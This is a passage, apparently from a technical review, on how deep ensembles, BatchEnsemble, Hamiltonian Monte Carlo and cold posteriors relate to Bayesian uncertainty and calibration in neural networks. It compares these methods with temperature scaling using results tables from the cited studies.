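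The approximation fails when there is only one peak. In the one-weight model with 8 successes in 10 trials, every training run ends at the same weight, so an ensemble has no spread and predicts exactly what a single network would. An ensemble also can't correct the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues analyzed in logistic regression, because the loss has a single minimum, so all the members are identical.

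Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead saw an ensemble as a way to combine models into a more powerful one. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the class is right but that we don't know which, so they argued that ensembles should do better when no single model is right. On their view, an ensemble should keep mixing several hypotheses as data accumulate, whereas a Bayesian average settles on one. Wilson and Izmailov expect deep ensembles to settle as well, because every member is the same architecture fitted to the same data. They add that a large network can represent so many functions that settling on one is usually desirable.

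### Empirical Bayes with a learned prior

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, claim that the averaging is exact rather than approximate. In empirical Bayes, one chooses the prior π using the data, here by maximizing the probability it gives to the training labels:

p_π(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) π(θ) dθ

The marginal likelihood is an average of likelihoods over the prior, so it can't exceed the largest likelihood. If the prior can have any shape, the marginal likelihood is highest when the prior puts all its probability on settings of θ that reach that maximum. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the same number at each of those settings, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of M maximum-likelihood networks, with probability 1/M on each, is one such prior, and averaging the networks' predictions is exact Bayesian prediction under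 it.

The proof is correct, but the learned prior is extremely strong. In the one-weight model, it puts all its probability on a success rate of exactly 0.8. The observed data have a probability of 0.0067 under this prior, compared with about 0.002 under the standard normal prior, but the learned prior leaves no uncertainty about the rate after ten trials. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors are arguably too strong and make Bayesian inference trivial.

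The theorem also doesn't explain why an ensemble should beat one network, since a prior with all its probability on a single maximum-likelihood network is just as optimal. It also assumes that the likelihood reaches its maximum, which never happens if the weights are unbounded and the network fits the training set perfectly. In practice, weight decay and early stopping keep networks away from the maximum too.

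This account's distinctive prediction is that ensembles could improve if the learned prior were more diverse or less concentrated. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point to a 2024 method by Wu and Williamson that replaces the point masses with broader distributions and reportedly performs well. They also discuss a theoretical analysis by Wild and colleagues, who keep the prior fixed and conclude that ensembles are Bayesian only if the members train jointly with a loss term that pushes them apart. This conclusion doesn't conflict with the learned-prior account, because whether ensembles are Bayesian depends on whether one may choose the prior after seeing the data.

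### Variation between training runs

A frequentist treats the true θ as fixed and asks how much the fitted network would change if someone collected new data and retrained it. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) connects this variation to a Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the label and the parameters. This equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. For the cat on grass, with members at 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. For the blurred photograph, where both members output 0.5, it is zero.

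They prove that, with two classes and many training examples, the mutual information is approximately

v / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability and v is the variance of the fitted one, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. One can estimate the same quantity without a prior by giving the training examples random weights, retraining, and repeating this many times. As n grows, the ratio of this bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian value approaches 1.

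The bootstrap estimate splits exactly into two parts, one due to the random seeds and one due to the resampled data. A deep ensemble varies only the seeds. Jain and Bates measured both parts by training an ensemble on each of several reweighted datasets. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across test inputs, expressed relative to the seed part.

| Dataset | Resampling part | Ordinary deep ensemble |
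|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

On these figures, seeds account for most of the variation, and an ordinary ensemble captures most of the variation due to seeds. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they target the dominant component of an asymptotically correct estimate.

That argument has a gap. The theorem assumes that the model is correctly specified and that the data eventually identify a single θ. Under those conditions, every training run that reaches the best fit ends at the same function whatever its seed, so all the variation comes from resampling. The experiments show the opposite pattern. Jain and Bates concede that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, and without them the theorem can't establish that variation between seeds has the right size.

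They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. A larger ensemble does make the averaged prediction depend less on the particular seeds. But adding networks can't show which rule is right for the cat on grass, where the average would stay near 0.5.

These interpretations differ on what an ordinary ensemble leaves out. If it approximates a model average with a fixed prior, it lacks the posterior's spread around each peak. On the frequentist account, it lacks the variation due to the data, which was roughly 17% to 35% of the total in Jain and Bates's experiments. Under empirical Bayes, it lacks nothing, given the prior it has learned. The poor results with bagging don't rule out the frequentist account, because bagging drops more than a third of the distinct examples from each member's training set, while the random weights that Jain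 and Bates used keep them all.

### Anchored ensembles

Pearce and colleagues proposed changing the training loss so that the spread of the members comes closer to a posterior. Ordinary weight decay pulls all the members towards zero. In an anchored ensemble, each member m draws its own point a_m from the prior and trains with the loss

NLL(θ) + ‖θ − a_m‖² / (2s²)

where s² is the prior variance of each weight. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the result as approximate posterior inference.

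A single weight with a Gaussian likelihood shows how good the approximation is. If the prior variance is 1 and the data alone would give the weight a variance of 1/k, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + k). A larger k means more informative data. Each anchored member ends at a weighted average of its anchor and the value that best fits the data, and these averages have variance 1/(1 + k)².

If the data don't constrain the weight, k is zero and both variances are 1, so the anchored ensemble is exactly right. With ordinary weight decay, all the members would end at zero, with no spread. At k = 1 the anchored variance is 0.25 when it should be 0.5, and at k = 9 it is 0.01 when it should be 0.1. Anchoring therefore preserves uncertainty in directions that the data don't constrain, of which a large network has many, but understates it in directions that they do.

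The missing variance is k/(1 + k)². Adding fresh noise of the same size as the existing label noise to each member's training labels would contribute exactly that amount. So in this simple case, an ensemble needs both random anchors and random data to reproduce the posterior.

### Giving each member its own posterior

If an ensemble lacks the spread around each peak, one could add it by fitting a local distribution, such as SWAG or a Laplace approximation, around each member. Wilson and Izmailov did this with SWAG and called the result MultiSWAG. On CIFAR-10 images with strong blur, MultiSWAG had a clearly better NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. With weaker blur, it helped mainly when the ensemble was small.

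Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea more broadly. They trained each network 30 times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film-review sentences and molecules, then built ensembles of up to 20 members. They used SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, a version of that approximation made more flexible than a Gaussian with a normalizing flow, and SWA, which uses only SWAG's mean and has no local spread. The table gives each method's average rank on familiar data, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

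| Each member is | NLL, 1 member | NLL, 5 | NLL, 20 | ECE, 1 member | ECE, 5 | ECE, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

A local distribution helped a single network, but with about ten or more members, the ordinary ensemble had the best average rank on both measures. Ranks don't show how large the differences were. On the molecules, however, some of the Bayesian ensembles were marginally better.

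Jordahn and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Ensembles with local distributions did better at every size, but with 10 or 20 members the advantage was very small and came with worse predictions on familiar data. The best local method also varied between datasets. On the molecule data, SWA ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs better than SWAG ensembles, so the improvement over ordinary networks came from moving the weights rather than from the spread around them.

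Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the results on familiar data. Drawing more than 200 samples didn't help, and fitting separate weights for the members gave almost equal weights. Shrinking the local distributions helped in nearly all the cases they tried. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both the full width and no spread, especially with 5 or 10 members. They had tuned each member's distribution separately, and averaging well-calibrated members tends to make an ensemble underconfident, so the full width was probably too large.

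The results don't refute the Bayesian reading, since the local distributions were crude and fitted separately. In practice, though, the results favour ensembles of ordinary networks. SWAG stores many sets of weights for every member, and the same memory could instead hold a larger ensemble.

### BatchEnsemble

Five networks need five times the computation and memory of one. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces this cost by sharing one weight matrix W in each layer. Member i uses

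W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and r_i and s_i are vectors that the member learns for itself. This amounts to rescaling the layer's inputs by s_i and its outputs by r_i, so a single batched pass can compute all the members. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

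Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, doubt that BatchEnsemble's members differ enough to count as an ensemble. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary and heavily corrupted images. They measured disagreement between members with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as above.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
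|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | – | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was hardly better calibrated than a single network, and its members made almost the same predictions. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the members' weights were nearly identical too.

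Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach are a vanishingly small subset of those available to separate networks. The members could still differ, because entries of r_i close to zero could switch off different hidden units in different members, but training didn't produce such differences in their experiments. Wen and colleagues had reported much better results, using wider and deeper networks and training for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that the larger scale explains most of the discrepancy.

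Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on tabular and time-series data, reporting that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles and clearly beats Monte Carlo dropout. In one test on California, a tabular regression dataset, they held out examples with extreme values of two features from training and tested on those examples. The root mean square error was about 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, and 0.54 for a single network. The deep ensemble's NLL was only slightly better than BatchEnsemble's.

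BatchEnsemble's members did differ in that test, but much less than separate networks did. The variance due to disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. On a second dataset, about diabetes, this variance stayed at or below 0.001 for both methods after the same kind of shift. In both 2026 papers, BatchEnsemble produced less disagreement than a deep ensemble wherever the deep ensemble's members disagreed substantially.

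On the California data, however, more disagreement wasn't necessarily better. An error of 0.18 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.03, while the average predicted variance was 0.11 for BatchEnsemble and 0.42 for the deep ensemble. A few extreme predictions could dominate these averages, but on this measure both methods overestimated uncertainty, the deep ensemble more so.

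## What happens when the Bayesian posterior is sampled accurately?

If a variational network or an ensemble gives poor probabilities, the cause could be a crude approximation to the posterior or the posterior itself. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) helps to distinguish the two because it has no systematic error in the limit of a long run. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied HMC to an image network, using far more computation than anyone would use in practice. The average of the sampled networks predicted better than a large deep ensemble on familiar images, but was no more accurate than a single ordinary network on corrupted images.

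### HMC on an image network

Izmailov and colleagues sampled the weights of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. Batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so they replaced it with a layer that normalizes each image separately. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which made HMC accept more of its proposed moves. They also left out the usual data augmentation, in which a network is trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, because it makes the likelihood random.

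Each HMC move should end far from where it started. If a weight has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation α, its simulated position oscillates with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, πα/2, the position depends only on the weight's random initial momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's standard deviation for α because most weights had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, a move takes about 70,000 steps, each requiring the gradient over the whole training set.

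They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 networks. This took as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training. Even on 512 TPU devices (Google's processors for neural networks), one sample took about an hour. Their deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000 epochs.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. It also shows how often each method predicted the same class as HMC. For HMC, this is how often one chain agreed with the other two combined.

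| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, ordinary | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |

HMC also had a better NLL than the deep ensemble, here and on CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a set of film reviews, but its ECE was only comparable. On CIFAR-10, the single network was very overconfident, while HMC's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy. The deep ensemble and the variational network were the best calibrated. Individual HMC samples were often highly overconfident, and averaging them corrected this wherever they disagreed. More accurate sampling therefore improved predictions on familiar images, but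 it didn't improve calibration over the deep ensemble and took about 2,400 times as much computation.

HMC's advantage in accuracy also depends on leaving out data augmentation, which someone who wants an accurate classifier would normally use. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained a single ResNet-20 with augmentation and got 92.2% accuracy, compared with HMC's 89.6%. The comparison is rough because the two networks differed in some details and HMC had about a fifth fewer training images.

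HMC was the least accurate method on corrupted images, although its difference from the single network is within the variation between runs. It was 6 percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble, a much larger gap. SGLD, a less exact sampler, was the most accurate.

### Did the chains converge?

A chain can look settled but miss regions that contain most of the posterior probability, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. They checked for this with a statistic called R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For three long chains, it is approximately

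R̂ ≈ 1 + (4/3) · V_between / V_within

where V_within is the average variance within a chain and V_between is the variance of the three chains' means. On CIFAR-10, R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights had very large values. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the chains had not mixed fully in weight space, but found no evidence of poor mixing in their predictions.

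However, R̂ can be below 1.1 even when the chains differ noticeably. Suppose the probability of "cat" for one image has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each chain. R̂ then stays below 1.1 if the standard deviation of the three chains' average probabilities is below about 0.08. Differences of that size can change the predicted class when two classes are nearly tied. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found more disagreement between these chains than chance would produce, especially on corrupted images.

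The results on ordinary images are probably reliable because, for the same amount of computation, one chain did almost as well as two or three. The results on corrupted images are less certain, since the exact posterior's predictions might differ from those of the three chains.

### Weights that the training data don't constrain

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) identified a cause of failure that affects even the exact posterior. In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black (zero) in every training image. The network multiplies the weights on these pixels by zero, so these weights don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats all weights as independent, the posterior for each of these weights is the same as its prior.

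This causes trouble when the border pixels light up in a test image. With prior variance α², they add a random amount to the input of each hidden unit, with variance

α² Σ_i x_i²

where the sum is over the pixels that were always black in training. If α² is 1/5 and 100 of these pixels have a value of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.2. Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this problem. The data provide no gradient for these weights, so the penalty shrinks them to zero, and the border pixels have no effect on the prediction.

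Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the effect of the noise, because the network is nonlinear. Suppose a ReLU unit would receive an input of −1 without the border pixels, and so output zero. With added noise of standard deviation 2.2, its average output is about 0.48. In a linear model, positive and negative noise would cancel, and the average prediction would equal that of the most probable weights.

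The same problem occurs whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior spread. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so no weight belongs to a single border pixel. But if every small patch of the training images satisfies the same linear relation, the filter's weights are still unconstrained in some directions. Noise tends to break these relations, while rotating or rescaling an image tends to preserve them. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the Bayesian networks did worst on noise and were most competitive on rotated or rescaled digits.

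To test the explanation directly, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The ordinary network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC on the ResNet-20 was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although HMC was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. The direct tests of the mechanism used small networks, so it isn't clear how much of this 25-point gap the mechanism explains.

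The posterior is correct in one sense, because the training images contain no information about what a bright border pixel means. But people know that a speck in the corner doesn't turn a 3 into an 8, and an independent Gaussian prior on each weight leaves out this knowledge.

Deep ensembles mostly avoid the problem because, in every member, weight decay shrinks the weights that the data don't constrain. Without weight decay, these weights would stay at their random starting values. An anchored ensemble would probably have the same problem as HMC, since it is designed to preserve the prior spread in unconstrained directions.

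Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a different prior for the weights in the first layer, called EmpCov:

N(0, cΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, c sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. A pixel that never varies has zero variance, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. It improved accuracy on most kinds of shifted data and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10.

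EmpCov didn't solve the problem completely. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it helped little without a further change to the prior, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC with EmpCov was still less accurate than an ordinary network. EmpCov also assumes that directions in which the training inputs don't vary are irrelevant. If one of those directions does matter for new inputs, a network with this prior would largely ignore it and might be confidently wrong.

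Sheinkman and Wade (2025) and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) report conflicting results on sampling, which don't settle how common such failures are.

### The cold posterior effect

Even on ordinary images, the exact posterior may not be the best distribution for prediction. Wenzel and colleagues raised it to a power:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

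Here T is the posterior temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a posterior with T below 1 is called cold. At T = 0.1, every training example counts ten times and the variance of a Gaussian prior falls to a tenth. As T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the most probable weights.

Posterior temperature is different from the temperature in temperature scaling. Temperature scaling changes the logits directly, while lowering the posterior temperature makes the sampled networks more similar to each other. In the one-weight model with 8 successes in 10 trials, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 reduces the weight's variance under the Laplace approximation from 0.33 to 0.033. The average prediction rises from 0.698 to 0.709, close to the 0.710 given by the most probable weight alone.

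This makes little difference for one weight, but Wenzel and colleagues found a large effect in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They sampled its weights using a version of SGLD with momentum. At T = 1, the average prediction was worse than that of a single ordinary network. Lowering T below 0.1 substantially improved accuracy and NLL, and also improved the Brier score and ECE. Even at T = 0.0001, the average was better than both the average at T = 1 and the single network. They called the improvement from lowering T the cold posterior effect.

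Earlier researchers had often used low temperatures too, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1. They asked why researchers should try to approximate the posterior more accurately if the exact posterior predicts poorly.

If the prior and likelihood correctly described how the data arose, T = 1 would give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data generated from the prior, where both HMC and the sampler they used to reduce computation did best at T = 1. A cold posterior that predicts better therefore points to an error in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

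### Data augmentation as a cause

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without data augmentation. They also tried both batch normalization and the replacement they had used for HMC, which normalizes each image separately.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
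| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

The lower temperature helped with augmentation and hurt otherwise. The sampler was the same in both cases, so sampling errors alone can't explain the effect here. Augmentation was enough to produce the effect, and the type of normalization made little difference.

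Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain the connection through the amount of information in the augmented copies. In their simplest example, the task is to estimate a mean from observations with variance σ². Augmentation makes B copies of each observation and adds independent noise with variance σ_η² to each copy. If one wrongly treats all the copies as independent observations, the likelihood needs a temperature of

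T* = (σ_η² + Bσ²) / (σ_η² + σ²)

to give the correct posterior. For ten copies with σ_η² = σ², this is 5.5, which is a hot posterior rather than a cold one.

However, standard practice with neural networks is to average the loss over the copies, so together they count as one example. In the same problem, this amounts to a temperature of 10 when the correct value is 5.5. Correcting for this requires a further temperature of 5.5/10 = 0.55, which gives a cold posterior. The correction is needed because ten noisy copies hold more information than one, as most of the added noise cancels when all ten are available.

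Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that another problem with averaging the loss is that it doesn't correspond to a valid probability distribution over labels. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy of an image and 0.5 on another, with "dog" as the only alternative. Averaging the log probabilities is equivalent to giving "cat" 0.67 and "dog" 0.22, which add up to only 0.89. Nabarro and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities or the logits over the copies before computing the loss, which gives a valid likelihood. The cold posterior effect remained, so the invalid likelihood can't be its only cause.

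Augmentation isn't necessary for the effect either. Wenzel and colleagues also observed it on IMDB without augmentation, but that evidence is weak because Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, rather than the reported 81%. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, where they produced the effect without augmentation in two other ways.

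### Curated labels, label noise and priors

The first was to curate the labels. Aitchison had proposed in 2020 that cold posteriors work because the creators of standard datasets discard ambiguous images. Suppose they keep an image only if S people independently choose the same label. The likelihood of that label is then p(y | x, θ)^S instead of p(y | x, θ), which is the same as using a temperature of 1/S for the likelihood.

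Noci and colleagues found that T = 1 was close to optimal on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN datasets without augmentation, even though both are curated. They then simulated stricter curation by drawing several labels for each image from a trained network and keeping only the images on which all the labels agreed. Curating only the training set made no difference, but curating the test set as well made colder posteriors perform better. Curation can therefore produce the cold posterior effect in an artificial setting, but these results don't show that it does so in real datasets. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes curation as only a partial explanation.

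Curation is one way a model can come to assume more label noise than the data contain. A simple regression problem shows why a lower temperature would help. Suppose the observations have a variance of 1 around an unknown mean μ, but the model assumes a variance of 4. Each observation y contributes exp(−(y − μ)²/8) to the likelihood, when it should contribute exp(−(y − μ)²/2). Raising the first expression to the fourth power gives the second, so a likelihood temperature of 1/4 corrects the mistake exactly.

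Noci and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Adlam and colleagues that found the effect in Gaussian process regression when the model overestimated the noise. The posterior has an exact formula in that setting, so overestimated noise can produce the effect even without inaccurate sampling.

Noci and colleagues also produced the cold posterior effect by training on random subsets of SVHN, without augmentation or further curation. Colder posteriors helped more as the training set shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096, which gave the prior more influence. Aitchison's account predicts that the benefit would stay the same, since taking a random subset doesn't change how the images were curated.

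This is good but indirect evidence that the prior contributes, since the experiment changed the amount of data and not the prior. Small datasets also leave more directions in weight space unconstrained, as with the black border pixels. Lowering T shrinks the prior's spread in those directions, which may be part of why it helps.

Wenzel and colleagues drew random ResNet-20s from the prior. A typical draw assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes, which is an unreasonable prior belief about photographs. Yet changing the prior variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect in their experiments, which used data augmentation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues didn't use augmentation, and found that HMC at T = 1 did better than ordinary training for every prior variance they tried.

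Better priors don't always reduce the effect. According to Noci and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails reduced it in fully connected networks. Nabarro and colleagues note that, in the same work, a prior with correlations between neighbouring filter weights made a ResNet more accurate but increased the effect.

### Underfitting as a necessary condition

None of these causes is necessary, because the effect can occur without each of them. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that underfitting is necessary, meaning that the effect can't occur unless the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely. A short calculation helps to explain why. Let L(θ) be the total training NLL, and apply the temperature only to the likelihood, so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T) p(θ). Then

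d E[L] / d(1/T) = −Var(L)

where the mean and variance are over networks drawn from this posterior. The variance can't be negative, so lowering T never increases the sampled networks' average training loss, and reduces it unless they all have the same loss. If the lower temperature also improves predictions on new data, the ordinary posterior was giving too much probability to networks that fit the training data poorly.

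A posterior can underfit because the label noise is overestimated, the prior is poor, or the loss is averaged over augmented copies, and these causes need different corrections. A lower temperature can compensate for any of them, but it may not help on other kinds of data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that T = 0.001 closed the gap between HMC and ordinary training on noisy MNIST digits, and suggested that cold posteriors might make HMC more robust to corrupted images. In later tests by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but hurt on other corruptions, and did not significantly improve results on average.

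Similarly, narrower local posteriors helped Jordahn and colleagues' ensembles in 2025, but this result is less informative about the exact posterior than the HMC experiments are. In practice, posterior temperature is another setting to tune on held-out data, and the best value depends on the metric. With HMC on IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL of the temperatures tested, but lower temperatures gave a slightly better ECE.

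## Do these methods calibrate better than simpler corrections?

Temperature scaling needs only one trained network and one number fitted on held-out data. A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training, and many Bayesian methods run each input through the network dozens of times. To justify the extra computation, these methods should give better probabilities than a rescaled single network, and ideally better than a larger network that uses the same computation. On data like the training data, ensembles usually beat a rescaled network on proper scores, largely because they are more accurate. Their advantage in calibration is clearer on shifted data, although the best-known comparison applied temperature scaling only to the single network.

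### What a fair comparison needs

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that one should compare likelihoods only at each method's best temperature, because tuning the temperature can change the ranking. Suppose network A has a logit margin of 4 and misclassifies 10% of inputs, as in the earlier example of growing logits, while network B has a margin of 2 and misclassifies 12%. B has the lower NLL, 0.367 compared with 0.418. With the best temperature for each network, A's NLL falls to 0.325 and B's barely changes, so A ranks first. To avoid holding out training data, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set into random halves, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, then average over five splits.

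ECE can't replace this score, because it isn't a proper score and its bias can differ between models. Ashukha and colleagues tried a refined version that puts the same number of predictions in each bin and measures calibration for every class, but the ranking of methods still changed with the number of bins.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but scores from different networks aren't directly comparable because each network makes different mistakes. If a network starts getting some of its low-confidence answers wrong, its AUROC can rise even though it has become less accurate. A fairer test sets aside the same share of inputs for every network, choosing those each is least confident about, and compares accuracy on the rest.

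Across the methods that Ashukha and colleagues tested, the rescaled NLL had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so a better value mostly indicates a more accurate classifier. A comparison should therefore also report accuracy and a calibration measure. It should report results on familiar and shifted data separately, because a temperature that suits one may not suit the other.

### Temperature scaling as the data shift

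Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven methods on images, text, online adverts and DNA sequences in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five intensities, but fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on clean images. The ensemble had ten networks, and the dropout and variational methods averaged predictions over 128 samples.

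The table shows how ECE varied across the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets and gives median ECEs for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, lower quartile | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet Brier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Single network with temperature | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
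| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.667 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer variational | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.766 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.723 |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, more than halving the median ECE on CIFAR-10. The rescaled network was better calibrated than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but its ECE rose much faster on the harder sets, reaching 0.180 at the upper quartile compared with 0.110 for the ensemble.

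The ImageNet columns show why ECE should be reported with a proper score. Dropout had a lower median ECE than the rescaled network, but a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network. The ensemble was best on both measures.

Temperature scaling and ensembles both performed less well on the advert data, where the task was to predict clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values. Temperature scaling worsened the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366, but its ECE of 0.100 was no better than the single network's. Dropout had the lowest ECE, 0.085, and a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the values were random.

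On MNIST, the variational network was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but did best under heavy shift. This ranking didn't hold on the other datasets, and Ovadia and colleagues couldn't get variational inference to work well on ImageNet or the advert data. On the DNA task, they tested the methods on a mix of sequences from bacterial classes seen in training and classes that weren't. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

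The ensemble in this benchmark used ten times the training of a single network and was more accurate as a result, but only the single network received a fitted temperature. It is unclear how much a temperature would have helped the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery found that the best temperature after averaging was always below 1, which raises confidence. Such a temperature, fitted on clean images, would also make an ensemble more confident on corrupted images, where it might already be overconfident. Rescaling every method could therefore shrink the ensemble's lead under shift.

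To check whether size alone explained the result, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks, which roughly quadruples the weights. They found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium and high levels of corruption. They found that five members gave most of the ensemble's benefit.

### How many networks is each method worth?

To compare methods at equal prediction compute, Ashukha and colleagues measured each one in units of separately trained networks. A method's deep ensemble equivalent is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that matches the method's rescaled NLL. Suppose ensembles of two and three networks score 0.72 and 0.69, and 50 dropout samples score 0.70. Interpolating between the two ensembles gives the 50 samples a deep ensemble equivalent of about 2.7 networks.

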